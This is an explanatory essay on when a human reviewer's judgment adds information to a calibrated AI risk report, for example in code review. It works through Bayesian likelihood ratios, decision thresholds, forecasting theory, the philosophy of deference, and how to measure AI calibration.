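# When a human reviewer's judgment adds nothing to a calibrated AI's report

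## What the AI reports and what the reviewer is asked to add

In human review of AI output, a person approves or rejects what an AI proposes before it takes effect. For example, an AI coding agent at a software company might rewrite part of the billing code and report a 10% chance that the change contains a serious defect, meaning one that would cause an outage or charge customers the wrong amount. An engineer reads the change and the AI's estimate, then either approves the change to go live or blocks it.

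Companies usually justify this step by calling the engineer a second check. Whether that's true depends on what the engineer can add to the number. If the 10% is trustworthy and already accounts for everything the engineer could notice, the chance of a defect is still 10% after the engineer gives an opinion, so the approval is a formality.

Real versions of the billing example exist. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores code changes for risk, lets low-risk changes from vetted automated sources go live without human review, and sends the rest to a person. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a guardrail for Prime Video that flags risky changes and leaves the final decision to engineers.

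Outside software, people rate AI answers, and developers use the ratings to train and evaluate models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) covers one such task, checking AI-written sentences for factual errors. People also approve the actions of AI agents. Claude Code, a coding agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or modified a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026, automatic permission decisions became the default on several plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Doctors weigh AI risk estimates when they diagnose patients. Public officials rely on AI classifications and summaries, which *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) discusses. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), notes that organisations are inconsistent in how they give humans a meaningful part in automated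 decisions about people.

### The report

The *report* is the probability that the AI states for the outcome. In the billing example, the outcome is a serious defect and the report is 10%.

Many of the numbers that AI systems attach to cases are not reports in this sense. Adams and colleagues explain that Meta's risk score is a percentile, so a threshold of "P50" lets through the safest half of changes. A percentile ranks a change against other changes but doesn't give its probability of failure. If incidents are rare, a change riskier than 90% of its peers may still be very unlikely to cause one. By contrast, *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source tool for the same job, produces a risk probability that a team can use to decide which changes a person should read.

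*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a language model assigns to the text it generates, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and the confidence it shows through behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can do well on one and badly on another. Reviewers normally see only the text, so the stated number is the one that matters for them.

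The report is *calibrated* if, among all cases given the report r, the outcome occurs in a share r of them. Of 1,000 changes with a report of 10%, about 100 should turn out defective. (A real batch will scatter a little. If the defects are independent of one another, the count will usually fall between 80 and 120.)

A calibrated report can still leave the reviewer plenty to add. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model which always answers with 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, although nobody can tell in advance which answers are right. Similarly, if 4% of all changes at the company are defective, an AI that gives every change a 4% chance of being defective is calibrated, but any engineer who can tell a rewrite of the billing code from a corrected typo will improve on it. The reviewer has nothing to add only when the report is calibrated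 and also draws on whatever the reviewer knows.

Calibration also needs checking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that a model gave itself an average 62% chance of resolving open mathematical problems but resolved 10% of them. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), by contrast, two of 15 models scored better than the human tester on the quality of their stated probabilities.

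### What the reviewer brings

The *verdict* is what the reviewer returns, which may be an approval, a rejection, or a probability such as 25%. The reviewer's *prior* is what the reviewer believed about the case before seeing the report. An engineer who knows only that 4% of the company's changes are defective has a prior of 4%, while one who has skimmed the new billing code and dislikes it might start from 15%. Often, much of that belief rests on information the AI has also used, such as the code itself and the company's record of past defects.

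Only the reviewer's *private evidence* can make a difference, meaning something the reviewer knows that bears on the outcome and that the report does not reflect. Suppose the engineer heard at lunch that the payments provider will switch off an old interface on Friday. The new billing code calls that interface, and nothing in the files the AI worked from mentions the switch-off. Private evidence can also come from material the AI had. If the AI misread a line of code and the engineer reads it correctly, the engineer's reading counts because the report does not reflect it.

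A reviewer can have evidence the AI lacks and still be less accurate than the AI. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small model, put here in medical terms. A patient's outcome depends on what the medical record shows, what the patient would tell a doctor in conversation, and chance. The algorithm has only the record but uses it precisely. A doctor has both sources but notes only whether each points to a better or worse outcome, and adds some random error. The algorithm can easily be more accurate than this doctor, even though the doctor's opinion carries information from the conversation that the algorithm cannot get. A second doctor, who uses the record just as crudely and ignores the conversation, is also less accurate than the algorithm and contributes only noise. A comparison of accuracy could therefore show that the algorithm is more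 accurate than both doctors without showing which doctor's opinion adds information.

Using *odds* makes it easier to calculate how much a verdict should change the probability. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a report of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* of a verdict is the chance of that verdict when the outcome is present divided by its chance when the outcome is absent. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If the engineer blocks defective changes three times as often as sound ones, a block has a likelihood ratio of 3 and turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. A likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the probability at 10%. The likelihood ratio has to be calculated among changes with the same report, since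 otherwise the engineer would get credit for differences that the AI had already detected.

Finally, someone has to act. The *decision threshold* is the probability at which the better action changes, and it depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the formula that Pauker and Kassirer derived in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient:

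threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H)

Here B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For the engineer, "treating" means blocking. If letting a serious defect through does five times as much harm as holding up a sound change, B/H is 5 and the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. If holding up a sound change does 1 unit of harm, then at a probability p of a defect, blocking prevents 5p units of harm on average and causes 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/6. At 10%, blocking prevents 0.5 units and causes 0.9, so the engineer should approve. At 25%, it prevents 1.25 units and causes 0.75, so the engineer should block.

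Thresholds differ a lot between settings, and even between cases in the same setting. Tuberculous meningitis is a brain infection that is nearly always fatal without treatment. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of clinicians' thresholds for adults who also had HIV. When the patient was very stable, the threshold for treatment was a 51.4% chance of disease, but when the patient was very unstable, it was 0%.

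### Three ways a verdict can add nothing

Suppose the engineer approves the billing change, but the company would have released it based on the 10% alone. Then the review made no difference in this case. If this happens month after month, there are three possible explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

The engineer may know nothing that the AI has not used, because both had the same code, test results and change history, and the AI got at least as much out of them. The engineer's verdict is then *redundant*, meaning that once the report is known, neither an approval nor a block shifts the probability from 10%. Asking the engineer to concentrate harder on the same material probably won't help much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the underlying problem as overlap between the information sources that a human and an AI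 each draw from a common pool. The paper examines how much an AI adds to what a doctor already knows, whereas review depends on how much the reviewer adds to what the AI already knows. The remedy is to give the reviewer access to a source the AI has not used, such as a call to the payments provider, or to stop asking for the verdict.

Or the engineer may have evidence that is too weak to change the decision. Suppose the engineer blocks the change because of a vague unease, and past blocks of that kind have had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which is a probability of about 14%. The verdict isn't redundant, because it shifts the probability, but 14% is still below the 17% threshold, so the company should release the change anyway. With a report of 10% and this threshold, a block should stop the release only if its likelihood ratio is above 1.8.

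Doctors face the same problem with laboratory tests. In an example from Boyles and colleagues, the threshold for treating tuberculous meningitis is a 2% chance of disease, and a negative test result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. A patient with a 30% chance of having the disease before the test still has about a 4% chance after a negative result, so the doctor should treat whatever the result is.

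Stronger evidence or a different choice of cases would help here. If the report had been 14%, the engineer's same vague unease would have raised it to about 20%, past the threshold. A weak verdict may also be enough for some lower-stakes decision. Boyles and colleagues note that a test that cannot change the decision to treat may still be worth doing to detect drug resistance. Similarly, an engineer's mild doubt might justify another round of automated tests but not a block.

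In the remaining case, the engineer knows something useful and approves anyway. The engineer did hear about Friday's switch-off, but a dozen more changes are in the queue and the AI has been right all month. If that news has a likelihood ratio of 3, it should have raised the probability to 25% and stopped the release, but the engineer left it out of the verdict. An extreme form of this is *rubber-stamping*, where the reviewer approves because the AI recommends it and would give the same verdict whether or not the AI was right.

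More evidence is the wrong remedy for an engineer who isn't using the evidence already available. Amin and colleagues mathematically separate what a piece of information would be worth under the best possible use from the loss that comes from using it badly. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask why people use information badly. Someone who misjudges how often the AI is right may only need to see its accuracy on cases kept out of its training data. Someone who knows how good the AI is, but still fails to follow whichever judgment is better in a given case, their own or the AI's, may lack the motivation to work through the case. Guo and colleagues suggest better incentives, clearer displays, or a procedure that forces the person to think. One such procedure is the *blind verdict*, which the reviewer records before seeing the AI's report.

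A log of approvals looks the same in all three situations, so it's easy to apply the wrong remedy. A company that sees its engineers approve nearly everything may tell them to be more careful. That could work if the engineers have useful evidence they aren't using, but if they have none, it mostly makes the queue longer.

### A thousand changes and three reviewers

One approval is too little evidence, so consider 1,000 changes that all carry a report of 10%. A *confidence band* is a group of cases with the same or nearly the same report. The report is calibrated, so 100 of the changes are defective and 900 are sound. Three reviewers each go through all 1,000 changes and either approve each one or flag it, which is a vote to block it.

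Reviewer A flags 60 of the defective changes and 90 of the sound ones. Reviewer B flags 15 of the defective changes and 135 of the sound ones. Reviewer C approves everything.

| Reviewer | Defective, flagged | Defective, approved | Sound, flagged | Sound, approved | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 90 | 810 | 150 |
| B | 15 | 85 | 135 | 765 | 150 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

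A and B flag the same number of changes, so a manager who counts only objections would consider them equally demanding. C's counts would be the same for an engineer who had nothing to add to the report as for one who recognised 60 of the defects and approved them anyway.

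## When the reviewer's own view is already contained in the report

Reviewer B's flags carry no information about defects. Of the 150 changes B flagged, 15 were defective, and of the 850 B approved, 85 were, which is 10% in both groups. The report already gave 10%, so anyone who knows the report can ignore B. Reviewer A's flags do carry information, since 40% of the changes A flagged were defective, compared with just under 5% of the ones A approved.

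Write Y = 1 if a change is defective and Y = 0 if it is sound, R for the report and H for the verdict. When the report is calibrated, the verdict is redundant exactly when

P(Y = 1 | R = r, H = h) = r

for every report r and every verdict h that occurs with it. In statistical terms, Y is independent of H given R, which means that every verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 within its confidence band. The equation has to hold band by band. An engineer might add nothing to reports of 1%, where the changes are mostly trivial edits, and a lot to reports of 30%.

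The engineer's verdict can still be useless if the report isn't calibrated. Suppose the AI gives some changes a 10% chance of being defective, but 20% of them turn out to be defective, both among those the engineer flags and among those the engineer doesn't. Then the company should treat a report of 10% as 20%, and it doesn't need the engineer's verdict to do so.

The condition comes from research on weather forecasting. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) show that one forecaster's prediction makes a second forecaster's unnecessary when the chance of rain, given both predictions, depends only on the first. Strähl and Ziegel (2015) call this property *cross-calibration* and study it in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. They call a forecaster *ideal* if the forecast makes the best possible use of that forecaster's own information, and *cross-ideal*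 if the forecast also takes in everything relevant that the other forecasters know. A reviewer can still add a great deal to an ideal AI's report if the reviewer has relevant information that the AI lacks.

In one of Strähl and Ziegel's simulations, the chance of an event is the average of two random numbers. The first forecaster sees both numbers and the second sees only one, so the second has nothing to add. (Confirming this from data is harder than stating it: with five possible forecasts each, the first forecaster passed the test in only 85% of runs, even with a million rounds per run.)

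### Why a report that used everything leaves nothing to add

Let X stand for everything the AI used, such as the code, the test results and the change history. The main case in which a verdict is redundant rests on two assumptions:

- The report is exactly the probability of a defect given X, so R = P(Y = 1 | X).
- The verdict tells nothing about the defect beyond X, so P(Y = 1 | X, H) = P(Y = 1 | X).

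The second assumption can hold even when the reviewer is good. The verdict may depend on the code in any way, and also on the engineer's mood or a coin toss, as long as the mood and the coin are independent of the defect given X.

Because Y is always 0 or 1, its average over a group of cases is the share of defects in the group. So E[Y | X], the average of Y given X, equals P(Y = 1 | X). The proof takes three steps.

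1. Put the two assumptions together: E[Y | X, H] = E[Y | X] = R.
2. The AI calculates R from X, so someone who knows only R and H knows less than someone who knows X and H. To get the first person's probability, average the second person's over whatever the first doesn't know: E[Y | R, H] = E[ E[Y | X, H] | R, H ]. This is the law of total expectation.
3. By step 1, the inner average is R. Someone who already knows R expects it to be R, so E[Y | R, H] = E[R | R, H] = R.

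The redundancy condition is E[Y | R, H] = R, where Y is the outcome, R is the AI's report and H is the reviewer's judgment. Averaging over H gives E[Y | R] = R, so a report that meets this condition is also calibrated.

Suppose that the 1,000 changes that the AI reports as 10% likely to be defective consist of 500 changes to invoices and 500 to tax calculations. The AI has taken everything into account, and 10% of each type are defective. The engineer distrusts tax code and flags 350 of the tax changes but only 100 of the invoice changes. Although most of the flagged changes are to tax code, 45 of the 450 flagged changes are defective and so are 55 of the 550 approved ones. The rate is 10% in both groups because the engineer sorted the changes by type, which the AI had already taken into account.

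Even an excellent engineer who reads code exactly as well as the AI, and would catch just as many defects working alone, would add nothing to the AI's report.

### What a single number keeps

*Sufficiency* explains how one percentage could replace thousands of lines of code. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) defines a summary of some data as sufficient for an unknown quantity if, given the summary, the distribution of the data no longer depends on that quantity. For someone estimating how often a coin lands heads, the number of heads in a series of tosses is sufficient, and knowing the order in which they came up doesn't help.

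The probability P(Y = 1 | X) is sufficient in the same sense. By Bayes' theorem, two changes with the same probability of a defect also have the same likelihood ratio, which measures how typical a change is of defective changes relative to sound ones. Within a confidence band, then, the code gives no further help in telling defective changes from sound ones. This applies only to whether there is a defect, and an engineer still needs the code to find and fix it.

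Sufficiency also lets us compare the reviewer with the report. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that two ways of ranking information sources are equivalent. Under the first, one source is at least as informative as another if adding noise to it can reproduce the other. Under the second, it is at least as informative if every decision-maker, whatever their prior and loss function, would do at least as well with it as with the other. A redundant verdict never ranks above the report, because a program that sees only the report can imitate it. For example, Reviewer B flagged 15% of the defective changes and 15% of the sound ones. A program that flagged 15% of the band at random would produce B's row of the table, apart from chance variation.

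Even when a report is at least as informative as the reviewer, in Blackwell's sense, the reviewer can still add to it. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, gives an example with two experts who only ever state 25% or 75%. Out of 16 equally likely cases, both say 25% in one, both say 75% in nine, and they disagree in six, with each expert giving the lower figure in three. The event occurs whenever they agree and never when they disagree. Both experts are calibrated. Each says 25% in four cases, for example, and the event occurs in one of them. They are also equally informative, yet someone who hears both always knows whether the event will occur. Ranking the AI against the reviewer therefore cannot show that the reviewer is redundant, because redundancy depends on how their errors are related.

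A reviewer's verdict can be redundant even when the reviewer's knowledge is decisive. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that two pieces of information can answer a question together even if each is worthless alone. Suppose a payments provider expects amounts in either cents or dollars, the new code sends either cents or dollars, and all four combinations are equally likely. The change is defective if the two don't match. The AI knows what the code sends and reports a 50% chance of a defect. The engineer knows what the provider expects and also says 50%. Neither number ever varies, so the engineer's adds nothing to the AI's. They would have to exchange the facts instead of the probabilities to find out for certain whether the change is defective.

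### Calibrated reports that leave something to add

Calibration alone is not enough for the proof. The AI that gives every change the company's average defect rate is calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg call a forecaster of this kind "clearly useless". Since R is the same for every change, P(Y = 1 | R, H) equals P(Y = 1 | H), and the engineer's verdict is as informative with the AI's report as without it.

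At the opposite extreme, a perfect forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is always right, which makes every reviewer's verdict redundant. DeGroot and Fienberg rank the calibrated forecasters in between by *refinement*, which for calibrated forecasters coincides with Blackwell's ordering. Roughly, a more refined forecaster's predictions lie closer to 0% or 100%. So if a calibrated AI gives nearly the same number to everything, a competent reviewer can probably add a lot. A wide spread suggests that the AI is more informative, but a second opinion can still be useful, as DeGroot's example of two experts shows.

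The number the reviewer sees can also contain less information than the AI's own estimate. Suppose that among the 1,000 changes with a report of 10%, the AI estimated 2% for 500 and 18% for the other 500, and the display rounded both to "medium, about 10%". The first group contains 10 defects and the second 90, so the rounded report is still calibrated. But an engineer using only the code that the AI read can tell the two groups apart. A flag from this engineer raises the probability from 10% to 18%, just over the 17% threshold from the billing example, so the company should block the change.

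The engineer would have to be good at sorting the changes, though. One who sorts 80% of each group correctly would flag 400 of the riskier changes and 100 of the safer ones. Those 500 changes contain 74 defects, or 14.8%, and the company should release them all.

Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, calls this kind of loss *grouping loss*, the gap between the information available and the information that the calibrated score uses. Tasche warns that it is easy to overlook when people train and calibrate a classifier. Here the first assumption of the proof fails, since R is no longer P(Y = 1 | X). The second assumption still holds, because the engineer has no evidence that the AI lacked. Paying an engineer to recover a distinction that the AI has already drawn is therefore wasteful when the company could display the unrounded number.

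### When the base rate counts twice

Suppose the AI reports a 90% chance that a change is defective, at a company where 10% of changes are. The engineer thinks 90% sounds far too high given how rare defects are, and adjusts it by the base rate. The report gives odds of 9 to 1 and the base rate gives odds of 1 to 9, so multiplying them gives even odds, or 50%. Whether this adjustment makes the estimate better or worse depends on where the 90% came from.

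In the first version, the AI learned from the company's own history. Out of 10,000 past changes, 1,000 were defective. A certain warning pattern appeared in 810 of the defective changes and in 90 of the 9,000 sound ones. Since 810 of the 900 changes with the pattern were defective, the AI reports 90% when it finds one. That figure already accounts for how rare defects are. The pattern is 81 times as common in defective changes as in sound ones, which raises the odds of a defect from 1:9 to 9:1. The right answer is still 90%, because if the engineer multiplies the odds by 1/9 again, the same prior is counted twice.

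In the second version, the developers calibrated the AI on a test set in which half the changes were defective. The pattern appeared in 450 of the 500 defective changes and in 50 of the 500 sound ones, which again gives 90%. At the company, where defects are rarer, the same pattern would appear in 900 of 1,000 defective changes and in 900 of 9,000 sound ones. Only half of the changes with the pattern are defective there, so the engineer is right to lower the estimate to 50%.

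One formula covers both:

corrected odds = reported odds × (odds of the local base rate / odds of the base rate behind the report)

In the first version the two base rates are the same, so the fraction is 1 and the report stands. In the second the fraction is 1/9 divided by 1, and the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1. A prior therefore matters only to the extent that it differs from the prior already built into the report. The engineer's sense that 90% is surprising doesn't help decide between the two versions. The engineer needs to either find out which cases the AI was calibrated on or count the outcomes of the company's own changes that received a 90% report.

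The same rule applies to narrower base rates. If 30% of one contractor's changes are defective, that is worth adding when the AI didn't know who wrote the change. If the AI had the contractor's record and used it properly, its estimate already accounts for that rate.

The formula itself assumes that the pattern is as common among defective changes at the company as among those in the test set, and likewise for sound changes. If the company's defects are entirely different in kind, changing the base rate won't correct the report.

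The second version is consistent with the redundancy condition. The engineer's knowledge of the base rate improves on the report because the report was calibrated on the test set but isn't calibrated at the company, where half of the changes with a report of 90% are sound. The correction is the same for every such change, so the company can make it once, in software. After that, an engineer who knows only the base rate has nothing to add.

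### Replacing one's own view or weighing it

Philosophers have long disagreed about what a person should do with their own reasons once an expert has given a view. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski hold that the expert's view should replace those reasons. Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger hold the *total evidence view*, that the person should weigh the expert's view together with everything else they know. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies this debate to AI systems that outperform people in some domain and sides with the total evidence view.

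The main argument for replacement, as Lange presents it, is about track records. If the authority is reliably right more often than you are, copying its view is your best way to be right, and any compromise between its view and yours risks making you less accurate. In the first version of the 90% example, an engineer who compromises on 50% will be badly wrong about a group of changes of which 90% are defective.

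The argument assumes that the authority is more accurate, but the redundancy condition requires that the report already contain the reviewer's view. If the less accurate doctor in Alur and colleagues' model always deferred to the algorithm, the decision would ignore whatever the patient had said in conversation.

The two views recommend the same number when the condition holds. Someone who weighs all the evidence correctly will notice that the AI has already used their reasons, give those reasons a likelihood ratio of 1, and arrive at the AI's figure. If the condition fails, only the total evidence view gives the right number. The engineer who has heard about Friday's switch-off should move from 10% to 25%, but replacement would keep the engineer at 10%. The total evidence view is therefore the correct account of what to believe, and replacement is the special case in which the reviewer has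 nothing new.

Replacement is easier to defend as a working rule, because people don't always weigh evidence correctly. Reviewer B may believe that the flags are informative, but if the company acted on them, it would hold up 135 sound changes to stop 15 defective ones, and a 10% chance of a defect doesn't justify a hold. Telling everyone to accept the report would prevent this, but it would also discard reviewer A's flags, which catch 60 out of 100 defects. The choice of rule therefore depends on whether the company has reviewers like A or like B, which it can't learn from a general argument about authority.

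Critics of replacement also raise objections that have little to do with the accuracy of a single prediction. Lackey argues that replacement can trap people in a community that has taught them to trust a bad authority, because they have set aside the reasons that might have made them suspicious. The redundancy condition rules this problem out by assuming that the report is calibrated. Jäger and Dormandy object that replacement separates a belief from its grounds. In Lange's example, a doctor who accepts an opaque diagnosis and stops reasoning about the patient depends on the AI without understanding the diagnosis. That can be a loss even if the diagnosis has exactly the right probability.

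Lange proposes deferring to a reliable AI by default and withholding or revisiting that deference in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the AI was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider. These match the ways the proof can fail. In the first two, the report may not be calibrated for the case at hand. In the fourth, the user has private evidence. The third matters because two forecasters who gave the exact probability from the same information could not disagree, so a difference between them means that they had different information or that at least one of them made a mistake.

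The proposal is less helpful on what to do next. Lange describes the user's reasons as something to combine with the AI's output, but the formal rule only lets the user defer or not defer. The engineer who knows about the switch-off should still rely on the AI, because the 10% is still the right place to start. Leaving the user to judge what the AI "plausibly" missed is also risky. An engineer who wrongly thinks the AI ignored the base rate will count it twice and feel justified.

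The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes experts who deserve deference because they have more data than you from those who deserve it because they are better at working out what given data support. DeGroot's definition of an expert requires both. You adopt an expert's probability without modification because you believe that they have all your relevant information, and possibly more, and that they process it as you would if you had it and the training. These two requirements correspond to the two assumptions of the proof. An AI with access to every log in the company has more data than the engineer, but if it habitually misreads one of the logs, it can still benefit from the engineer's reading. An AI that reasons flawlessly but lacks the news about Friday needs to be given that news. Once it has the news and has updated its report properly, the engineer's verdict is redundant.

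More recently, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) asked in *Deference Done Better* how much you must defer to someone to let them decide for you. They propose a principle called *total trust*. You totally trust an expert about a quantity if, for any number t, learning that the expert's estimate is at least t would make your own estimate at least t, and likewise for "at most". They prove that you totally trust an expert about everything if and only if, for any decision, you prefer acting on the expert's probabilities to acting on your own. This is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a shorter proof of the link with accuracy.

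Total trust is weaker than the older principle of *Reflection*, which requires you to adopt the expert's exact probability once you learn it. If an engineer who has read the change and formed a view h should adopt the report r on seeing it, whatever h was, then P(Y = 1 | R = r, H = h) = r, which is the redundancy condition. On a single question, such as whether a change is defective, total trust can hold while Reflection fails.

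Dorst and colleagues give a small example of this, which carries over to code review. Suppose there are four equally likely changes. The AI reports 100% for the first, which is defective, and 0% for the fourth, which is sound. It reports 60% for the second and third, of which only the second is defective. An engineer who knows all this, but not which change is on the screen, totally trusts the AI about defects. If the engineer learns that the report is at least 60%, they put the chance of a defect at two in three, and if they learn that it is at most 60%, they put it at one in three. But if they learn that it is exactly 60%, they put the chance at 50%.

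Now suppose that blocking a defective change saves 9 units of harm and blocking a sound one causes 11, which puts the decision threshold at 55%. Without the report, the engineer is at 50% for every change, approves all four and saves nothing. Taking the reports at face value means blocking the first three, which saves 9 + 9 − 11 = 7 units. Treating a reported 60% as 50% means blocking only the first, which saves 9. The engineer does better by deferring to the AI than by deciding without it, and better still by combining the two judgments. A LessWrong post on *local trust*, based on the same work, concludes more generally that you can regard someone as better than you on a question in every respect and still improve on their answer by adding what you know.

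So even the strongest kind of superior accuracy doesn't make the reviewer redundant, and superior accuracy on a single measure is a still weaker reason to think so. Dorst and colleagues show that you can expect an expert to have a better Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) and still have no reason to prefer the expert's decisions to your own.

In the four-change example, the engineer contributes the fact that only half of the AI's 60% reports come true. This fact applies to every 60% report, and nobody has to read code to use it. Once someone has established it, software can make the adjustment, and this engineer has nothing further to add.

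## Checking whether the AI's stated confidence can be relied on

A company needs records to learn that an AI's 60% reports come true only half the time. It should store each report with the date and the model version before anyone knows how the case turns out. It should also decide in advance what counts as a serious defect and how long to wait for one to appear, for example 90 days after release. Once the outcomes are known, the company compares the reported probabilities in each confidence band with the share of those changes that were defective.

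Suppose the company does this for 1,000 changes:

| Report | Changes | Defective | Share defective | Gap | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 1% | 0 | 6.93 |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0 | 9.50 |
| 10% | 80 | 16 | 20% | 10 points | 13.60 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 | 4.80 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

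ECE = sum over bands of (share of cases in the band) × |average report − share defective|

Only the 10% band has a gap, so the ECE is 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008, or less than one percentage point. The gap still matters because the company blocks only changes with a reported risk above 17%, so it releases the 80 changes in this band, which contain 16 of the 41 defects. With so few changes in the band, the true defect rate could plausibly be from 13% to 30%. The reported 10% is almost certainly too low, but it's less certain that the company should block the whole band.

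The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between report and outcome, where a defect counts as 1 and a sound change as 0. A defective change with a report of 10% contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and a sound one with the same report contributes 0.01. The last column adds up to 34.83, so the score is about 0.035. Lower is better, and an AI that gave every change the average defect rate of 4.1% would score 0.039. That AI would also have an ECE of zero, so a company that chose by ECE alone would pick it, even though its reports don't help distinguish defective changes from sound ones. The Brier score avoids this problem because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the ECE depends on where the bands begin and end, a choice that researchers rarely justify.

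A third measure, the AUROC, covers only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested on open mathematical problems had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%, but its AUROC was 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving and 5 of the other 70, so its stated confidence was somewhat useful for choosing which problems to attempt.

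Mistakes in recording outcomes will also look like bad calibration. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. In the original scoring, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. But an audit showed that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". After a provisional correction, the share fell to about 50%.

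### Subgroups, reviewed cases and new models

A report can match the defect rate in several large groups of changes and still be wrong for every change in them. Suppose the AI reports a 10% chance of a defect for each of 400 changes. Half are to billing code, half went live on a Friday, and each combination has 100 changes. The defective ones are 20 of the Friday billing changes and 20 of the non-billing changes from other days. The defect rate is then 10% for billing code, for other code, for Fridays and for other days, but it is 20% for Friday billing changes, which is above the threshold.

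*Multicalibration* means calibration within many overlapping groups at once. It would catch this problem only if someone had listed Friday billing changes as a group. Nobody can list every possible group, and smaller groups leave fewer cases in each band. If the company tests 50 groups at the usual 95% level, it should expect two or three to look miscalibrated by chance, so it should use new cases to recheck any group that looks miscalibrated.

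Changes can also be grouped by the reviewing engineer's verdict. If the AI's report is calibrated both among the changes the engineer flags and among those the engineer approves, the verdict adds nothing to the report.

The company should repeat the check on the cases that reach a reviewer. In the first example, if only changes with a report of 10% or more go to the engineer, the engineer sees 100 changes, and the ECE for those is 0.08, ten times the overall figure. Blocked changes are harder to check because they never go live, so nobody sees whether they would have failed. Running a random sample of them in a test environment provides some of the missing data.

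Every model update requires a new check, because newer models can be worse. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst Brier score of the 15 models, although it was one of Google's most recent. Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. Yorke tested an older model, GPT-4o, in eight configurations on the same questions. Each time, Yorke used the same rule to select answers for human review, based on a score extracted from the model's output. The rule flagged 0.9% of answers under one configuration and 41% under another.

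### How many cases a claim of high confidence needs

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate that n cases without a failure can't rule out at 95% confidence. So 3,000 cases without a failure support a rate below about 0.1%, and 300 support only a rate below about 1%. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

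The cases have to be independent. If changes come in batches of ten that share a template and fail together, 3,000 changes provide about as much evidence as 300. *Blind Spots* (2026), which tests models on command-line tasks, resamples whole tasks to estimate its margin of error, because several attempts at one task aren't separate pieces of evidence.

The AI's stated confidence is hardest to check for rare, severe failures, because greater harm lowers the decision threshold, and a lower threshold takes more cases to test. In the billing example, 17 clean cases are enough to show that the failure rate is below the 17% threshold. When letting a failure through does 100,000 times as much harm as a needless hold, the threshold is about 0.001%, and showing that the failure rate is below it takes roughly 300,000 clean cases. A company that releases 1,000 changes a month would need 25 years to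 collect them, and would have to start again with a new model. Tests on deliberately difficult cases may expose such a failure sooner, but they don't show how often it happens in normal use. A company that accepts the AI's number for failures this rare is relying on the reasoning behind it, because there is no adequate track record.

### How well calibrated current models are

Developers publish little about whether their models' stated confidence is reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documentation of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

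Independent tests show that the best models can be close to calibrated on short, well-defined tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a median expected calibration error of about 0.07 for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 slightly understated how often it named the right author, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash overstated it by a very large margin.

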